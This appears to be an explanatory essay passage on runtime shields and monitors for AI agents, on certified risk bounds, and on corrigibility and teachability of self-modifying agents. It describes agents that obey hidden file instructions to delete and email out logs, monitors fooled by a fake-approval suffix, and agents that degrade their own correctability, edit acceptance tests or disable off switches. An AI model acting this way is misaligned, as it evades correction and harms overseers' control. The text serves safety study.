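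If the logs contain too few results for an action, its confidence set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. The shield then treats the action as if it always had its worst outcome. Engineers have to list the possible outcomes themselves, and the guarantee fails if they leave one out. They also have to decide how many results to use before they look at the logs, because an agent's earlier results influence what it tries next.

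The risk calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let $V_k(s)$ be the highest risk of reaching a harmful state within $k$ more actions from state $s$. With no actions left, the risk is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere. For each additional action,

$$V_k(s) = \max_{a}\;\max_{q \in C_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'} q(s')\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $a$ ranges over the actions the shield permits in $s$, and $C_{s,a}$ is the confidence set for that action. The formula picks the most dangerous permitted action and the most dangerous probabilities that the logs allow.

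Because the calculation assumes the worst choice at every step, its result holds for every agent behind the shield, including a hostile one that remembers the whole transcript. With $\delta=0.05$, the company can be 95% confident that no agent's risk exceeds the calculated risk, and it can replace its model without repeating the calculation. The bound that Wan and colleagues proved for arbitrary planners has the same property, but it takes the monitor's error rates as given, whereas this bound is calculated from logs.

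A program chooses the table's entries. It starts by permitting every action, then forbids them one at a time until the calculated risk is within the company's budget. It begins with actions that add much risk and that a useful agent seldom needs. Under Baheri and Wei's assumptions, this always succeeds because a shield that permits only halting has a risk of 0.

### Seven agents behind one shield

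Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a grid of 49 squares, where they could calculate the exact risk. Without a shield, the worst possible controller entered the harmful area almost every time. With a shield built from 12,000 logged episodes, the certified risk was 7.2% and the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified one. But the shield forbade half of all state-action pairs, about twice as many as it would have if the method could have used all the recorded data.

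The file system logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler method treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, so it assigned harm a probability of zero and forbade nothing. A hostile controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade about four of the 96 entries, which stopped the hostile controller and still let the scripted agent complete 99% of its tasks.

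They then tested seven controllers behind one such shield: the scripted agent, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two randomness settings each. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the controller. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, so the average rate is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

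Some agents completed as many tasks with the shield as without it, or more. The largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes without the shield. With the shield, it did no harm and still completed 55.3% of its tasks. The middle model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. It had been changing permissions before getting confirmation, and when the shield blocked that call and let it try again, it went back for the confirmation. At one setting, the smallest model began every episode with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

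These models are much weaker than the agents companies use today. The proof doesn't depend on how capable the agent is, but whether its premises hold might. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model's output becomes an action only when a separate program executes it. A shield in that program works whatever the model writes, as long as the agent has no other route to its tools. A more capable agent is more likely to find another route, or an outcome the engineers didn't list.

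### The assumption that halting is safe

The certificate rests on four assumptions:

1. Given the current predicates and the next action, nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next.
2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that reaches a harmful state stays there.
3. Halting leads with certainty to a safe state, from every state that isn't already harmful.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

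Treating all harm as permanent is merely cautious. The assumption about halting is much stronger, because it gives the agent a fallback that works from any half-finished task, and general-purpose agents have no such fallback. The assumption is true by construction in the simulated file system, where an episode ends when the agent halts.

Halting a real system often does not make it safe. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut it down in a prescribed order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled stop. In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and their capacity takes several days to return.

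Halting the system may also be impossible. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In incidents where an agentic system could in principle have been stopped, people mostly lacked the technical means to do so.

When a shielded agent halts, it hands control to a human. This is always safe only if people can put things right from every state short of permanent harm, which would make all those states recoverable. But the monitor was supposed to identify which states are recoverable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of runtime monitors for agents, proves no separate result about escalation to a human. It covers escalation only where we can model the human as an oracle whose rulings never lead to a violation. Perez doubts that people are that reliable, because they lose vigilance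 when they monitor a process that rarely needs them.

### An example in which halting can fail

The numbers in the following example are invented. Oversight of an agent is intact ($O$), degraded ($D$) or lost ($L$), or the agent has stopped safely. The lost and safely stopped states are permanent.

| State | Permitted action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $O$ | Work | $D$ with probability 0.01, otherwise $O$ |
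| $O$ | Halt | Safely stopped |
| $D$ | Restore | $O$ with probability 0.8, otherwise $D$ |
| $D$ | Halt | Depends on the assumption |

If halting from $D$ is always safe, no permitted action can lead to $L$, so the risk from $O$ is 0 over any number of steps.

Now suppose halting from $D$ fails with probability 0.1. For example, the latest snapshot may be unusable, and one time in ten the staff who take over cannot recover without it. We start with $V_0(O)=V_0(D)=0$ and $V(L)=1$.

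With one action left, working in $O$ leads only to $O$ or $D$, so the risk there is still 0. In $D$, the more dangerous choice is to halt:

$$V_1(O)=0, \qquad V_1(D)=\max(0,\;0.1)=0.1.$$

With two actions left, the agent can move from $O$ to $D$ and halt there:

$$V_2(O)=0.99\times 0+0.01\times 0.1=0.001,$$

$$V_2(D)=\max(0.8\times 0+0.2\times 0.1,\;0.1)=\max(0.02,\;0.1)=0.1.$$

With three actions left,

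$$V_3(O)=0.99\times 0.001+0.01\times 0.1=0.00199.$$

A company that ran 1,000 such tasks could lose control in about two of them. The risk over $k$ steps is $0.1\,(1-0.99^{k-1})$, which rises to 6.3% for 100 steps and approaches 10% for very long tasks.

The certificate covers every agent, including one that halts at the worst moment, and the shield is never allowed to forbid halting. If the task starts in $D$, no shield can bring the worst-case risk below 10%, even though an agent that always restored oversight before halting would never reach $L$. There is therefore no longer a shield for every risk budget.

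The company could make restoration part of the stop, as a chemical plant does with its controlled shutdown. In state $D$, a stop order would freeze all of the agent's work except restoration, and people would take over only once they had a usable snapshot. This brings the risk back to 0 in the example, where a failed attempt to restore does no damage. In practice, some attempts will make things worse, and some emergencies won't leave time to try.

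The 10% would have to come from drills, because ordinary logs contain few handovers. Without drills, the method would have to assume that halting from $D$ always fails, and the three-step risk would be 0.0199. With the same $R$ and $\delta$ as before, even 300 drills without a failure would leave failure rates of up to 11.8% in the confidence set. The formula is loose for rare events, and a calculation designed for them would give a lower figure.

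### Which capacities can be written as predicates?

A runtime monitor can enforce a boundary that depends on overseers only if its predicates describe what the overseers can do. For the database agent, the predicates might look like this.

| Capacity | Possible predicate | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | A test entry from the last minute has reached a log that the agent can't edit | The log server |
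| Undo | A snapshot from the last hour has passed a test restore | The backup system |
| Shut down | The halt channel answered its latest test signal | The server that runs the model |
| Understand | None that settles the question | |

The shield could then permit deletions only while the snapshot predicate is true and, once logging fails, permit only restoring or halting. Ordinary access control can't do this because it permits or forbids a tool regardless of the circumstances. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a rule whose violation depends on earlier steps can only be enforced while the agent runs.

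A live halt channel also has to verify who is using it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

Ray distinguishes facts that a monitor can check exactly from those that need a judgement. A payments assistant can enforce a daily limit on transfers by adding them up. A rule against sending personal information to unapproved recipients needs a judge, often another language model, to decide whether a message contains any, and this judge will make mistakes. Whether reviewers understand a system is even harder to check, because the message doesn't contain the answer. A log can show that a reviewer opened and approved a change, but not that she understood it.

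Wan and colleagues prove how much this costs. Suppose a certain kind of merge is acceptable if the reviewers understand the agent's changes and unacceptable if they don't. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the monitor permits it when it shouldn't, and $\beta$ the probability that the monitor refuses it when it would be fine. Let $d$ measure how much the monitor's readings differ between the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. Then

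$$\alpha+\beta+d \ge 1.$$

If the readings are identical, a monitor that permits at most 5% of the unacceptable merges must refuse at least 95% of the acceptable ones. With $d=0.3$, it must still refuse at least 65%. More computing power doesn't change these limits, because the readings lack the information needed to do better.

Wan and colleagues describe ways to avoid the dilemma. Engineers can exclude the bad situation in advance, for instance by limiting the agent to the pace and kinds of change for which reviewers have passed planted-fault tests. The monitor can also permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as changes that staff can reverse completely without understanding them. Otherwise the system switches to its fallback, but this won't work if the fallback is the same reviewers.

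Including people in the state description also weakens the assumption that the environment treats every agent alike. A file system handles a deletion the same way whoever requests it, but reviewers may check a trusted model's work less carefully or find a new model's changes harder to follow. A company that replaces its model could keep the parts of the certificate that concern files and backups, but would have to test its reviewers again.

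### Readings that the agent can influence

A predicate is only as reliable as the measurements used to evaluate it. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studies monitors in mobile phone networks, which rely partly on measurements from handsets that an attacker may control. Random measurement errors make a monitor gradually less reliable, but deliberate ones can remove its guarantee abruptly. Once an attacker controls enough measurement channels, safe and unsafe courses of events can produce identical measurements, so no monitor that reads those channels can tell them apart.

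In the simplest case, several sensors each report whether a usable snapshot exists. If one of three reports is false, the monitor can go with the majority, but if one of two is false, it has no way to determine which is correct. Sensors beyond the attacker's reach are therefore especially valuable. In Al-Eryani's example network, three such counters raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. A monitor that reads only the agents' own messages can't tolerate any, so the monitor, like the staff, should rely on the backup system instead of the agent.

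An accurate reading can also mislead. Al-Eryani notes that a device can accurately report a bad condition that it deliberately caused. The database agent could delete records by mistake and then take a new snapshot. The predicate "there is a snapshot from the last hour" would be true, but the snapshot would lack the deleted records. A better predicate would also compare the number of records in the restored copy with an earlier count.

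Judges that read text are easier to mislead. Ray added a 16-token suffix, about a dozen words, claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. For eight of 11 judges, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### What the predicates leave out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting how well a task will go, yet differ in something needed to choose a safe action. For example, a predicate that records only whether a snapshot exists has the same value an hour after the snapshot as ten days after it, but restoring the ten-day-old snapshot would erase thousands of legitimate changes.

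Baheri and Wei test for such gaps by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next one. They found no sign that it did in the file system when they used all four predicates. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test detected a problem in four of the seven state-action pairs with enough data. Such a test can reveal missing predicates but can never prove that the set is sufficient.

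They also prove that if the unrecorded history changes the outcome probabilities by a total of at most $\eta$, it adds at most $T\eta/2$ to the certified risk of a task with $T$ actions. For ten actions, an $\eta$ of 0.01 is enough to use up a risk budget of 5%. For a migration with 1,000 actions, $\eta$ would have to be below 0.0001 to stay within the same budget, which no company could realistically verify from its logs.

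Adding predicates reduces the gap but requires more data. Twenty predicates define more than a million states, and the logs would cover few of them well enough for the monitor to permit anything risky.

Time causes a similar problem because Baheri and Wei count executed calls and assume that the predicates don't change while the shield is blocking a proposal. While an agent waits overnight for approval, its snapshot gets older, and the only administrator who can restore it may go home. The monitor would have to read the predicates again right before each action, and the certificate would have to cover changes that happen without any action by the agent.

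### Late alarms and false alarms

A monitor can recognise a failure and still raise the alarm too late to help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated robot arms, saving the state of each run at short intervals and returning to the saved states to see what could still have succeeded. For one robot, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing gave a reasonable chance of success. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery movement, the number rose to 34. Because the state of the arm was the same in both cases, the increase is direct evidence that recoverability depends on the available fallback. But for a weaker version of the robot, the same movement reduced the number of recoverable runs. When continuing was the only option, every monitor raised most of its alarms after the last recoverable point.

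False alarms can make even an accurate monitor do more harm than good. In these experiments, about 14% of one robot's runs failed. Ending a failed run immediately saved time worth about 0.23 resets, while ending a successful run by mistake lost the equivalent of about 1.3 resets. Even a monitor that caught every failure immediately would therefore be worse than no monitor if it interrupted more than about 2.8% of the successful runs. For one of the real monitors, the limit was 1%, but it interrupted 7% of successful runs.

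Language-model agents show the same effect. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compares runs of the same tasks with and without intervention. In one setting, intervening rescued 7 tasks that would have failed but ruined 11 that would have succeeded.

Strict thresholds make this worse. Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss at most 5% of violations, and all of them had to block everything. This was partly because the threshold was set using only half of the test set's 35 violations, too few to certify such a low rate. In live runs, a strict monitor reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and left the completion rate almost unchanged, but 30 attacks still succeeded.

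How a monitor responds to an alarm matters, as well as the threshold that triggers it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025) monitored simulated household agents and intervened when the estimated chance of staying safe fell too low. Asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Halting it at the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but preserved fewer of the completed tasks.

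Exact predicates can avoid much of this loss. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes simple checks on a tool's inputs and the state of a database that made agents safer and more successful, because the actions they blocked would have silently corrupted the data. The language model that went back for its confirmation improved for a similar reason.

How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what it is trying to prevent. The robot's failures only wasted time, so only a few false alarms were acceptable. Suppose instead that one in 1,000 of the database agent's calls is a wrong deletion that would cost €100,000, and that each stop costs €500. A monitor that caught every wrong deletion would be worth having even if it also stopped nearly 20% of the harmless calls. If the error were a wrong merge that staff could repair for €50, stopping the agent would cost more than the mistake,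 even when the alarm was correct. The company should therefore set strict thresholds for actions that its staff could not repair, and let the agent make small mistakes that they could fix.

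## Does the definition hold when the AI changes itself?

The shield in the previous section gives the same guarantee whichever model proposes the actions, so the guarantee would still hold if the agent rewrote itself between tasks. But the shield only blocks actions. Overseers who find a fault also want the agent to stop repeating it, and they usually try to do this with feedback or retraining. A self-modifying agent, which can change its own parameters, learning rule or procedure for accepting changes, may reach a state in which these corrections no longer work.

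Suppose the database agent keeps merging the records of fathers and sons who share a name and an address. The administrators mark 50 of these errors, and the agent learns to keep relatives' records separate. A year and many self-modifications later, it begins to merge the records of business partners. The administrators mark 50 of those errors too, but the agent separates only the marked pairs and keeps merging others. The administrators can still observe and understand the errors, undo each one and shut the agent down, but they can't fix the agent.

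Under the definition, this state is recoverable if the company can manage without the agent, because the administrators can switch it off and merge records by hand. If the company depends on the agent, the administrators can only let the errors continue or accept a shutdown that may do more harm. The definition still applies to a self-modifying agent, since the state it describes includes the AI. But self-modification gives the system another way to leave the recoverable set, and a company has to test for it separately.

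### Teachability

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call the missing property teachability. A self-modifying agent is teachable if, after any sequence of self-modifications that its safeguards permit, it can still absorb new information from people, such as corrections, revised rules and different goals, and use it in its decisions. The agent must generalise from a correction, not just run an update procedure. The agent that separated only the 50 marked pairs had accepted every correction it received but did not generalise from them.

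Changes to three parts of a learner can block correction:

- **What it can represent.** An agent that simplifies itself for speed may drop distinctions that don't affect its score. If it no longer distinguishes customers who agreed to receive letters from those who didn't, a correction about consent will look like a random exception.
- **How it updates.** The agent may give human corrections less and less weight compared with task reward. If it cuts that weight by 20% every month, about 7% remains after a year. If the effect is proportional to the weight, the staff then need about 15 times as many corrections to achieve the same change.
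- **Which changes it accepts.** The agent may adopt a rule that rejects any change that would make it easier to correct, because such changes put its score at risk.

An agent doesn't have to be hostile to make itself harder to correct. Corrections often lower the score it is trying to raise, so a change that weakens them can look like an improvement. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary neural networks can also lose their ability to learn as training continues. They hypothesize that the problem will be worse in self-modifying agents, which could select such changes repeatedly, but they don't claim to have observed this in deployed systems.

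Their own experiment is small. They trained one model on a synthetic classification task and stopped when the sizes of its training steps added up to a set limit. They trained a second model of the same kind to more than twice that limit. Then they gave both models the same correction and measured how much each improved on new examples.

| | Stopped at the limit | Trained past it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original task | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
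| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of change in the parameters | 0.080 ± 0.052 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the gain from the correction fell by about 12%. A company that tested only accuracy would have missed such a drop. But the difference in gain is 0.0006, and both error ranges are more than five times as wide, so the drop could easily be due to chance. If the ranges are standard deviations and the runs are independent, researchers would need about 570 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The researchers also trained the model for longer rather than having it modify itself, so the experiment shows what a loss of teachability might look like but doesn't establish that self-modification causes one.

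### Two conditions for accepting a change

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a self-modification only if the agent performs at least as well as before and its response to correction stays above a set minimum. To test the second condition for the database agent, staff could give a copy of the new version 50 marked errors, then try it on 500 similar pairs it has not seen. If the correction cuts the error rate on those pairs from 20% to 5% in the current version but only to 16% in the new one, the company should reject the new version, even if it is faster and makes fewer errors overall.

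The minimum has to stay fixed. If the company compares each version only with the previous one and accepts a 2% loss of response each time, the response could fall to 36% of its original level after 50 versions.

The rule extends an earlier one from Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. That version limits the complexity of the models the agent can adopt, and accepts a change only if the measured error rate falls far enough:

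$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{old}} - (2\varepsilon + \tau).$$

Each measured error rate may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, so a measured drop of $2\varepsilon$ could come entirely from measurement error. The term $\tau$ is the real improvement that remains after allowing for that error. If the agent starts with a true error rate of 10%, the best model within the limit has a rate of 4%, and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the rule can accept at most six changes.

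The limit on complexity matters because an agent whose set of possible models is flexible enough to fit any answers to 50 cases could satisfy 50 corrections without learning anything about a 51st case. The 2025 paper proves that learning from a limited sample remains possible for every distribution of data only if the complexity of the full set of models the agent could reach stays bounded. This is a worst-case result, and the paper acknowledges that large neural networks often learn much better than such results suggest. The proof also assumes that the data come from one unchanging source, but a company's customers change. The newer rule replaces the complexity limit with a direct test of teachability, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

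*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule whose second condition was a working undo. Language models proposed changes to an agent's prompts, tools and settings for 600 tasks. The test applied each change in many simulated situations, tried to reverse it, and checked whether the original state had returned. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent's capability, 197 (about 41%) failed. A richer set of undo operations made it possible to reverse 191 of those 197, so failing the test doesn't mean a change is impossible to undo. The study covers only the software around a model, and changes to the model's parameters would need a different test.

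### Errors in repeated tests

A company that tests hundreds of versions will accept some bad ones by chance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly revised their own prompts, memory and tools. When the agents accepted every change that scored higher on a fixed set of test tasks, about 46% of the accepted changes made them worse. A method that demanded stronger evidence and rationed the permitted errors across rounds cut this to about 3%, and the agents still improved substantially.

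Limiting the share of bad changes makes sense for performance, because later versions can make up for a small loss, but it is less suitable for correction. If the company accepts 100 changes and three are bad, the system may leave the recoverable set if just one of those three blocks all further correction.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the probability of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the agent. If every test carried the same risk of error, the overall risk would grow with the number of tests, as it does for a monitor that checks many proposals. But if the first test is allowed a 2.5% risk, the second 1.25%, and so on, the total never exceeds 5%. Later changes then need more and more evidence to pass, so the company will reject more good ones.

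These guarantees depend on valid tests, which self-modification can undermine. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that accepting a change alters the conditions it was tested under. An agent may also learn which proposals exploit the test's remaining errors. The paper corrects for the first effect but doesn't prove that its combined methods are safe when the agent chooses its own proposals.

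### Who controls the rule?

An agent that can edit the acceptance rule has a reason to weaken it, because the rule blocks some changes that would raise its score. Suppose the database agent proposes replacing the 50 marked errors in the correction test with 50 easier ones. The proposal passes both conditions because it doesn't change the agent's performance or its response to correction, but it leaves the second condition testing almost nothing.

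The 2025 paper considers holding changes to the rule to the same conditions as any other change. But the agent might also edit whatever enforces that requirement, and the paper doesn't claim to solve this regress. The practical answer is to keep the rule, the test data and the power to install a new version on a system that the agent can't write to, and to have people approve any changes there. The people who run that system then become part of the fallback.

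### Five objectives in strict order

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* starts from the agent's objectives instead of an outside test. It gives the agent five, in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Preserve people's access to the off switch.
3. Say nothing false.
4. Avoid side effects, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation.
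5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety objectives. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible side-effect penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet the paper's conditions. Acting without approval moves the first objective from 1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 68 points. The agent could gain at most 67 points in return, with 44 from truthfulness, 21 from side effects and 2 from the task.

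The single-step theorem concerns one round, in which neither the agent nor the human sees the whole situation. The agent sends a message, then chooses whether to act at once, wait for approval or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either approves the action or shuts the agent down. Nayebi proves that an agent that perfectly maximises these objectives always waits, leaves the switch working, never lies and causes as few side effects as possible. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. This holds even if the human makes poor decisions.

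Waiting for approval takes a lot of work, though, because somebody would have to check every merge. The third objective also gives the maximum score to an agent that says nothing, so it doesn't ensure that overseers learn what they need to know.

### Many rounds, and agents that make agents

The multi-step theorem covers $T$ rounds and allows for mistakes in the agent's learned objectives and planning. It also lets the agent create other agents, which inherit the same five objectives, as Soares and colleagues' condition on successors requires. The probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most

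$$\varepsilon\, C \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{-t},$$

where $\varepsilon$ combines the two kinds of mistake, $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, each round adds more to the sum than the one before. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the sum is about 17 after ten rounds and about 340,000 after a hundred. If $C = 1$, keeping the bound below 5% for a hundred rounds would require $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.00000015, which no learned objective is likely to achieve.

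The gaps between the weights also have to be larger than anything the agent could gain in later rounds. Nayebi calculates that suitable weights can achieve this only if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/3 at best, but $\gamma$ actually has to be below 1/9. The gap for the fourth objective is at most its weight, $\alpha_4$, while the possible later gain exceeds $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because each of the first three weights is larger than $\alpha_4$. An agent with such a low discount factor would hardly take account of anything two rounds ahead. For higher values of $\gamma$, Nayebi proposes limiting the size of the rewards.

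The multi-step theorem's guarantee of benefit is even weaker. It requires the worst expected value of a safe step to be at least $B$, the highest value any step can have. This is possible only if every safe step has an expected value of exactly $B$, and the theorem then allows no error. The single-step result is more useful because, with exact objectives, vigilance and caution, the expected benefit can't be negative, and small errors reduce it only slightly.

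*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes turning an ordinary goal into one under which the agent accepts updates and is penalised for creating other agents that don't. But neither this method nor Nayebi's five objectives would ensure teachability, because an agent can accept every update and still learn little from it.

### Useful but uncorrectable, and the reverse

Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since a corrigible agent can do harm if its overseer approves everything. In his example, the task is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1, so even a vigilant human would have ended up with −1. The example thus violates caution as well as vigilance.

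The same independence is one reason the acceptance rule has two conditions. A new version of the database agent could beat the old one on every measure of usefulness and still be impossible to correct, so performance tests cannot replace a test of correction.

### Why no general check exists

Designers can give every successor the right objectives, but an attacker or a faulty self-modification could overwrite them. Overseers would then want to know whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no procedure can answer this correctly for every possible agent and environment.

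Suppose a procedure could determine whether any given agent will ever violate corrigibility. Take any computer program $P$ and build an agent that runs $P$ one step at a time, disables its own off switch if $P$ finishes, and does nothing else. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if $P$ finishes, so the procedure could determine whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve this problem, which is known as the halting problem.

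The result rules out a check that gives a correct answer for every agent, but people can still prove things about particular agents. An agent that can only read files, for example, can't disable anything. A check can also return "unknown", and a cautious company can reject every version that gets this answer. This would also reject some safe versions, and an agent that rewrites itself freely may produce few versions that anyone can verify.

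A general check is possible if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi describes a procedure that simulates the agent many times for that number of steps, adds random noise to protect confidential data, and reports "safe" if the estimated share of runs with a violation is below one quarter. An agent that disables its switch in one run out of ten would therefore usually pass. To be 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than one run in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 simulated runs without a violation. The simulation also has to include the overseers, since their reactions affect whether the agent stays correctable.

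### Approving one period at a time

A company can use this finite case by approving each version for a limited period and checking it again before the next. It should limit the number of self-modifications in each period as well as the length, because an agent that changes itself 100 times a day would make 700 unreviewed changes in a week. The company also has to check the state at the end of the period, because an agent could behave perfectly for a week while making itself indispensable. Small risks also add up, so a 0.1% chance per week of losing the ability to correct the agent becomes about 5% over a year.

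Each renewal needs new tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models repeatedly optimise programs that check permissions. One optimisation stored the result of an earlier check and reused it until the user's access token changed. This was safe until the researchers introduced a kind of permission that someone could withdraw without changing the token. In 22 of 48 histories, choosing programs by their old test scores then kept an unsafe one in use, although the archive already held a correct one each time.

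After the tests were repeated under the new conditions, the original set of tests detected no remaining unsafe programs. Independently written tests still found three, compared with 25 when the old scores were used. Repeating the tests therefore helps a great deal, but only with the failures they cover. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, add that overseers need fresh evidence about their own controls whenever an agent changes the way it improves itself. For the database agent, this means repeating the correction test and the shutdown drill as well as the accuracy tests.

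Keeping an earlier version gives the company something to run if a new one fails. Rejecting bad proposals doesn't provide this fallback. In 14 of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the program in use had already failed and so did every proposed replacement. In all 14, keeping the current program let the failure continue, while restoring the original program ended it. But an old version may also fail under new conditions. When another change made every stored program invalid, the only safe option was to pause, which in practice requires a safe way to stop.

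Restoring the old version may also leave the fault in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) stresses that a rollback covers only the copies and descendants that overseers have found. In one experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, a contaminated benchmark led an agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. If the database agent stores such instructions in its memory, an older model that reads the same memory may repeat the newer one's mistakes. The company should therefore repeat the correction test on the old version, with the memory and tools it would inherit, before relying on it.
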